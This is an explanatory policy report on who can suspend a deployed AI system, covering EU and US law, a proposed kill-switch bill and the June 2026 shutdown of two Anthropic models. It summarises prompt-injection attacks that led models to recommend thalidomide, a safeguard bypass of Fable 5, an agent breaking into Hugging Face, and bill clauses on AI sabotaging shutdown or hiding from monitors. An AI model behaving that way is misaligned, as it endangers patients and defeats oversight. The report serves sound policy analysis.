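# Who should hold the authority to suspend a deployed AI system

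## What does it take to suspend an AI system that is already in use?

AI companies discover some of the dangers in their models only after the public has started using the models. By then, other organisations have often built the models into their own software, so suspending a model affects people who have never heard of the danger.

Since September 2026, hospitals have been able to connect ChatGPT to Epic, software that holds patients' records. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), a clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or whether anyone has altered the medication. The launch partners include Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that the connection is read-only, so the model cannot place an order or change a record,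 and that clinicians remain responsible for decisions about care.

Now suppose that a researcher with no tie to OpenAI or the hospital finds a way to make the model recommend a harmful drug. Researchers have done something close to this in the laboratory. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) attacked three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an input that the model takes for instructions rather than data. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations. Two of the three recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient every time; the third refused. In a refined attack on larger models, GPT-5 and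 Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Newer models have replaced these, and the refined attack assumed malicious code in the user's browser. OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with connected records, but that figure covers 27 clinical tasks and does not measure resistance to an attacker.

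The researcher can write to OpenAI, the hospital or a regulator. A clinician who notices bad advice can report it to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). However, none of these reports suspends the system. The hospital's administrator could switch off the connection at the hospital, OpenAI could switch it off everywhere or take down the whole model, and a government could try to make OpenAI do so.

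### Suspension and its neighbours

Deployment puts a system into real use. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act calls this "putting into service" and defines it as supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. In the example, OpenAI is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The same article distinguishes two ways of taking a system back. A withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies once deployers have the system, and aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. If OpenAI stopped signing up new hospitals but left existing ones connected, that would be closer to a withdrawal. Article 3 does not define suspension, which ordinarily means a temporary stop that someone can later lift. A suspension can apply to everyone or only to some users or functions. A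 clinician who loses access may not be able to tell at first whether the system has been suspended or recalled.

Milder measures exist too. Throttling slows a system down, for instance by capping requests per hour or reducing its computing power. A rollback returns users to an earlier version. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a House of Representatives bill from the summer of 2026, lists both, along with disabling a single capability. Rollback would help the hospital only if the older version lacked the flaw, which is far from certain because Lee and colleagues broke six models of different sizes from three companies.

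*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a range of responses, from blocking particular users to full shutdown. In one hypothetical case, a company temporarily suspends part of its service without shutting down the model. The company has raised its hourly limit on prompts, and political operatives use the extra capacity to run a destabilisation campaign with automated agents. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts that limit several months later.

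### Hosted models and published ones

OpenAI can cut the hospital off because the hospital has no copy of the model. When a clinician types a question, the hospital's system sends the text to computers that OpenAI controls, where the model runs and produces an answer. If those computers stop replying, the hospital immediately loses access to the model. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but considers a global one almost impossible.

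Suspending a model is harder when users run their own copies. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own premises and connected it to Epic. Over five months, 1,028 people there used it. If a researcher found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, Alibaba could delete the download page, but the hospital's copy would keep working. The hospital could turn off its copy, but every other holder would have to do the same, and nobody has a list of them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their scheme to models whose access the developer or another upstream party controls, and call such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. This limit affects any plan for sharing authority.

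Keeping a model's parameters secret does not guarantee that its developer can suspend it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, trains it further for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The developer has a contract with that firm but cannot shut the model down itself, because it does not run the computers.

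### Four powers

"Shutdown authority" combines four separate powers: requesting a stop, deciding on it, carrying it out, and restoring the system afterwards. Each power has different requirements. A researcher may know enough to request a stop but have no standing to decide on one, while the only company able to carry it out may also have the most to lose from it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes lawmakers who want kill switches for leaving unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

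In the case of ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac, an outside company requested the suspension, the regulator decided when to stop and restore sales, and the manufacturers were responsible for removing the drug. Valisure, a company that tests medicines, found that ranitidine could produce the carcinogen NDMA, and in September 2019 it asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recall every product containing it (Valisure, *FDA Citizen Petition #2*). The FDA made its decision in April 2020, but even then it asked the manufacturers to remove the drug, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA allows reformulated ranitidine back on the market*. Restoration took far longer. The FDA approved a reformulated tablet in November 2025, after the drug had been off the US market for five years (FDA, 2025).

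In an AI case from January 2026, the powers were divided differently, because governments could restore access but only the companies could make the repairs the governments required. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were generating fake sexual images of real people. Indonesia announced a temporary restriction on 10 January and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same a day later, each for its own territory only, Fortune (2026) reported. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the authorities said access would return once xAI and the social network X complied with domestic law and built stronger safeguards. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. Indonesia followed after X put in place measures that an official promised to keep verifying, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported.

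People who draft suspension rules tend to give the least thought to how a system is restored. The House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a suspension and require the company to carry it out. The company could seek reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

### Where a stop can happen, and who controls it

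Whoever controls the hardware or software that an AI service runs on can stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the possible stops into levels, from physical infrastructure to software. Each level offers both narrow and broad stops, and has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out an order but need not have built the model. Colgan and colleagues name many of these owners. For a service like the hospital's, the levels are roughly as follows.

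| Level | Who controls it | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The model's provider, or the business running the application | Block one user | Block all of one customer's accounts |
| Application | The hospital's administrator, or the supplier for all hospitals at once | Turn off the records connection in one hospital | Turn it off in every hospital |
| Model service | The developer, or the cloud company serving the model | Disable one capability | Take the model offline for everyone |
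| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Data centre | The operator; for grid power, the utility or grid operator | Disconnect some of the machines | Shut the whole site |
| Chip | The operator today; a licensing authority under some proposals | Disable one chip | Refuse permission to a whole class of chips |

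Tools for the upper levels are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Stops at lower levels are harder to carry out. Colgan and colleagues point out that a network block has to reach many private parties and that one missed path can defeat it. They call cutting the grid connection the least precise and costliest step. It may not work quickly either, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost the grid.

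Control through chips is further off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes, among other controls, chip kill switches and limits on the links between chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a chip that works only while the authorities keep sending it a signal, perhaps every minute. This design would shift the power to carry out a suspension from the operator towards whoever sends the signal.

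A broader stop does more collateral damage because it takes down everything that depends on the same layer. Blocking an attacker's account affects only the attacker. If the hospital turns off its records connection, its clinicians go back to reading charts. Taking the model offline cuts off every other hospital using it, along with programmers and schools that the flaw may never have affected, and shutting the data centre can also take down services unrelated to the model. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident.

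Blocking one account achieves nothing if an injection attack works from any browser, and an agent that has escaped its operator may require several broad measures at once. O'Brien and colleagues propose arranging fallback systems for dependent customers in advance to reduce the damage from a suspension. Without such preparation, the only options may be to shut down the whole system or do nothing. Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, complained of such an all-or-nothing choice in the government directive of June 2026, which led to two Anthropic models going offline.

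### False alarms and misses

Whoever decides can err by suspending a system that was not dangerous enough to justify it (a false alarm) or by leaving a dangerous one running (a miss).

Suppose, in a hypothetical year, outsiders report 1,000 flaws, of which 20 warrant suspending the system. A lenient rule, which requires only modest evidence, might catch 18 of the 20 but also stop the system over 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so nearly three in four stops would be false alarms. A stricter rule might cut the false alarms to 10 but catch only 12 of the dangerous flaws, raising the misses from two to eight. As long as some harmless reports look like dangerous ones, changing how much evidence the rule requires reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both.

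Where to put the bar depends on what each error costs. Let *C* be the harm from a needless stop, *D* the harm from a miss, and *p* the probability that the system is dangerous. Stopping is the better bet when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If failing to stop a dangerous system would do nine times as much harm (*D*) as stopping a safe one (*C*), a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify a stop. If the two harms are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%. A narrow stop has a smaller *C*, so a hospital can sensibly turn off one connection on a suspicion that would not justify taking the model away from everyone. Nobody has good figures for *C* and *D* in AI, and the two harms fall on different people. The provider loses revenue in a false alarm, while a patient may be harmed if a dangerous system keeps running. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives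 "are just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI responders who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they are still unsure by then, they must pause it. But the rule helps only if there is an alert. When Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

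### Why vehicles and drugs are useful comparisons

There are almost no records of outsiders formally asking for an AI system to be stopped, but decades of similar requests for cars and medicines are on record. A recall petition is a formal request for a public authority to have a product taken back or repaired, or at least to investigate whether it should be. In the United States, anyone can send a defect petition to the vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, or a citizen petition to the FDA, though drug companies and others also use citizen petitions for other purposes. The agency must answer but need not agree. Cars and medicines resemble AI systems in relevant ways: very many people use them, some faults appear only in use, and the maker knows more about them than anyone else but also earns money from continued sales. The petitions and the agencies' answers record who asks, how long a decision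 takes and how often the request succeeds.

Two differences limit the comparison between suspending a hosted AI model and recalling a car or a drug. A provider can stop a hosted model remotely in minutes, whereas a recalled car may stay on the road until its owner takes it to a garage, and a bottle of pills may sit in a cabinet for years. Stopping the model can also affect every user at once, so a mistaken shutdown does much of its damage before any review can begin, while a mistaken car recall unfolds slowly enough to be cancelled before it reaches most of the cars. However, the provider can restore the model far faster than a manufacturer can restock a pharmacy.

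## Who can suspend a deployed AI system under the law today?

The company that runs an AI system can usually suspend it whenever its contracts allow, without having to show any danger. Few laws specifically give anyone else the power to suspend one. The European Union's AI Act does, though some of the most relevant parts do not apply yet. The United States has several bills but no federal statute granting such a power. When its government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export controls.

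### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the AI Act require companies to stop high-risk systems themselves. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a hospital, must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. The deployer does not need permission or proof to do this, but it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay.

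The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a European hospital that suspects a problem with its AI system today is free to switch it off, but the Act does not yet require it to.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, have had enforcement powers over AI systems since August 2026. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to put its case first, though the authority can skip that step in urgent cases.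 If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states must then take appropriate measures too, unless one of them or the European Commission, the EU's executive, objects within three months. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months to settle the matter. The company can appeal against the original order in the courts of the country that issued it.

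Postponing the rules for high-risk systems also weakens this procedure, because an authority can hardly find a breach of requirements that do not yet apply. It can still enforce the Act's outright bans, such as the ban on AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways. It can also use the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it poses a serious risk that no milder measure would remove. The drafters of that regulation had physical goods in mind, so an authority that used it against a chatbot could expect a legal challenge.

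The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has authority over general-purpose models, such as those underneath ChatGPT. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set this requirement for withdrawing a model, only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The article also sets no deadline. The provider has a right to be heard and can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but filing a challenge does not by itself pause the decision. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Where one company makes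 both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can also supervise the application.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the national authority, including the researcher who found the flaw in the hospital's system. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. This makes the right weaker than a defect petition to NHTSA. It is also weaker than the right to complain under EU data protection law, which lets complainants go to court if a data protection authority fails to report on progress or outcome within three months.

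Even fewer parties can bring concerns to the AI Office. Article 89 gives the right to complain about a general-purpose model only to companies that build on it. A scientific panel of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, can send a "qualified alert", with reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model, but the alert does not require it to investigate the model or suspend it.

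### National orders against chatbots

Italy used data protection law to suspend ChatGPT before the AI Act applied. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, the country's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a suspension, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

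In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but a regulator has much less leverage over a provider that denies its authority than over one that wants to stay in the market. The Garante did not have to find in either case that the model itself was dangerous, which made the orders quick. But the same power would be of little use against a model that handles personal data lawfully but gives lethal medical advice.

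Few governments followed Indonesia and Malaysia in restricting Grok in January 2026. Most of those that objected to its fake sexual images investigated it but left it running. Branch's *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* lists inquiries in the European Union, Britain, India, California and Arizona. California's attorney general also sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand to halt the creation and distribution of fake sexual images of minors. The demand covered only one kind of output, so xAI could comply and keep the chatbot online. If a company ignores such a demand, the attorney general has to go to court. X said it had added safeguards, but according to Branch, users could still get sexualised pictures of people in revealing clothing.

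The EU had a faster way to act against Grok than anything in the AI Act. Its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures against a very large platform such as X if there is a risk of serious damage to users. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the platform has broken the law. But this power covers only very large platforms, so it would not apply to a chatbot that hospitals use through their own software.

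### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The most detailed US proposal for a suspension power is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies only if the operator also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model during its first year on sale, when outsiders are most likely to find its flaws. The homeland security secretary could fix this, because the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment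 and every year after that.

A covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop its model from running, to cut off users, to suspend individual accounts and to shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary decides whether to order a stop, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. Before giving an order, the secretary has to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The House of Representatives text recognises four kinds:

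- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

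None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the secretary could suspend a few accounts and leave everyone else connected. The company must preserve the model's parameters and its activity data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA then verifies this by audit or inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress.

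The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking does not pause the order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and under the bill, no answer counts as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could thus last a week without the secretary having to reply, and an official who is unsure has no incentive to do so. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not specify whether it may suspend the order during the review, although courts ordinarily can.

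A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days. The penalty is a smaller threat to the largest developers, but the secretary can also have the attorney general sue.

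The bill gives outsiders no formal way to start a suspension. Incident reports come from the company, and outsiders cannot file a petition that the secretary must answer. The researcher could write to CISA, but the agency would not have to reply. The bill also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, so the researcher may never learn whether an incident took place. A hospital that loses access to its model gets a notice, but only the company under the order has the right to seek reconsideration or review. Because an order has no expiry date, the secretary never has to justify keeping it in force.

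### Whether the bill would have reached the June jailbreak

Lieu and Moran cited the government's 12 June action against Anthropic in the press release announcing their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Yet the bill would probably not have authorised a stop in that case. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards of the model Fable 5, which then identified security vulnerabilities and demonstrated how to exploit them. The account mentions no deaths, economic damage, resistance to a shutdown or concealment, which rules out the first three kinds of incident.

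The remaining ground is loss of control. A secretary determined to act could argue that a jailbroken model behaves contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples. But the definition also requires the model to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and a jailbroken model is typically doing what its user asked for. The bill never defines "operator". If the word covers a customer who runs the model, the customer intended the goal and no control has been lost. If it means only companies that offer the model to others, the secretary has a better case, though still a strained one. Under either reading, if the Amazon researchers found the method during structured testing, the bill's exclusion for tests would mean that no covered incident had occurred.

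The sponsors' description of their bill is broader than its text. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the secretary's emergency power begins only after an incident. The bill refers to a "credible risk", but in the part about which shutdown tools companies must maintain. If a researcher demonstrated a dangerous jailbreak before anyone had exploited it, the secretary could not use the emergency power on that evidence alone. For dangers of this kind, the bill sets a far higher threshold than the comparison of *C* and *D* would suggest, which means more misses but fewer false alarms.

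The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes tests and covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Arguably, the agent's activity stopped being a test once it attacked another company. A court would have to decide, and it would be better for Congress to settle the point in the bill's text.

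### Rival proposals

None of the federal proposals is law. They also disagree on who should hold the switch.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | The homeland security secretary | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | The company that developed it | One senator blocked a fast-track attempt in September |
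| AI Emergency Button Act, House (the Kean bill) | Developers would have to install a switch | Introduced on 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The federal government, in the revised version | Introduced; sponsor revising it |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, starting with approval before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Discussion draft |
| Governor Newsom's executive order | Nobody yet | Issued on 18 September |

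Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, apparently the bill numbered S. 5417, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. Eight days later, Targeted News Service carried Representative Tom Kean's announcement of a House bill with the same title.

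Kennedy's approach would guarantee that a switch exists, but the only party able to use it would lose revenue by doing so.

Three further proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This power would be useful, but it differs from suspension because no hospital yet depends on the model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, nobody would have a new way to stop a model before 2028.

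Federal proposals differ on how much room states would have to create their own powers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws and keeping more protective ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would combine a power to block models with a duty of care for AI firms, while overriding state AI laws.

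California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, and Feldgoise and colleagues count it among the recent kill-switch proposals. But an executive order directs the state's own agencies. California can suspend a driverless-car company's permit because state law requires the company to have one, while a chatbot needs no such permit. A general power to shut down a private company's model would almost certainly need a state statute, which Congress could override.

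Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. If Lieu has to reintroduce his, his prospects would improve in one respect, because House Democrats, who take the majority in January, have elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

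### Courts and requests from outside

People outside companies and government have no formal way to trigger a suspension, so they have tried other ways to stop AI systems, such as asking the government to stop using them. In early 2026, Branch, who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that federal agencies should suspend Grok until a full safety review was complete. He says this needs no new law. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, already instructs them to reassess an AI system when new evidence of risk appears, and to stop using it if they cannot reduce the risk enough. In his view, the fake images were such evidence, and suspending Grok would be an ordinary precaution that presumes no wrongdoing.

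Branch's legal argument is sound on the agencies' authority. A government department can stop using a product without cutting off anyone else's access, much as the hospital can turn off its records connection. Branch's stronger claim, that the agencies were *obliged* to suspend Grok, is harder to defend, because the guidance lets agencies judge whether they can reduce a risk. More than thirty public-interest and technology groups had raised concerns about Grok with the White House months before Branch wrote. At the time of writing, agencies were still using it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced that it would be added to the Defense Department's networks. Agencies do not have to answer an essay or an open letter, so the government could expand its use of Grok without explaining why the objections were wrong.

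Another way to suspend a system is to sue. A court can order a company to stop doing something, and in an emergency a judge can issue a temporary order within days. The party asking usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order would. The hospital's researcher would find this difficult, because courts generally hear cases only from people who have suffered or face an injury themselves, and the researcher is not a patient.

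On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit is only weeks old and has not halted development at any of the five companies.

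The nonprofits have a plausible claim to standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that California law have had to show that they lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Proving that AI development is an unfair business practice will be much harder. A judge would also have to define which models count as the most advanced, which Congress has been unable to agree on. Because the suit targets future development, even a complete victory might leave every model that hospitals use today running.

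## What happened when the US government forced two models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The case shows in unusual detail how a government can stop a model that the public is already using, although much of each side's account comes from unnamed sources.

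### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a request if it looks like part of an attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners received it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

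Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account of how this began, from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them.

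On Friday morning Bessent met other senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow, but he did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

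A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. He wrote that, "until further notice", the company needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m.

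The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company says it did so because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The result was the complete shutdown that officials had demanded at 1 p.m.

### How each model came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces them. The members asked what evidence the department had, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide. Ted Lieu,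 who later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, was one of the signatories.

Mythos 5 returned first, though it had the weaker safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the recipients as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

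On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. It had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence either, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have access. In practice, the government still influenced access after lifting the legal restriction.

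Anthropic also made promises. DW reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that it agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own list is longer:

- earlier access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards
- quick notice to the government of significant jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the industry

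Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In a statement on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Another company in Anthropic's position could not tell from these statements whether a better classifier would be enough or whether it would have to make similar promises.

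### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides accept that the bypass worked but disagree about what it made possible. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

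Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the demonstration had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company added on 30 June. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could do it.

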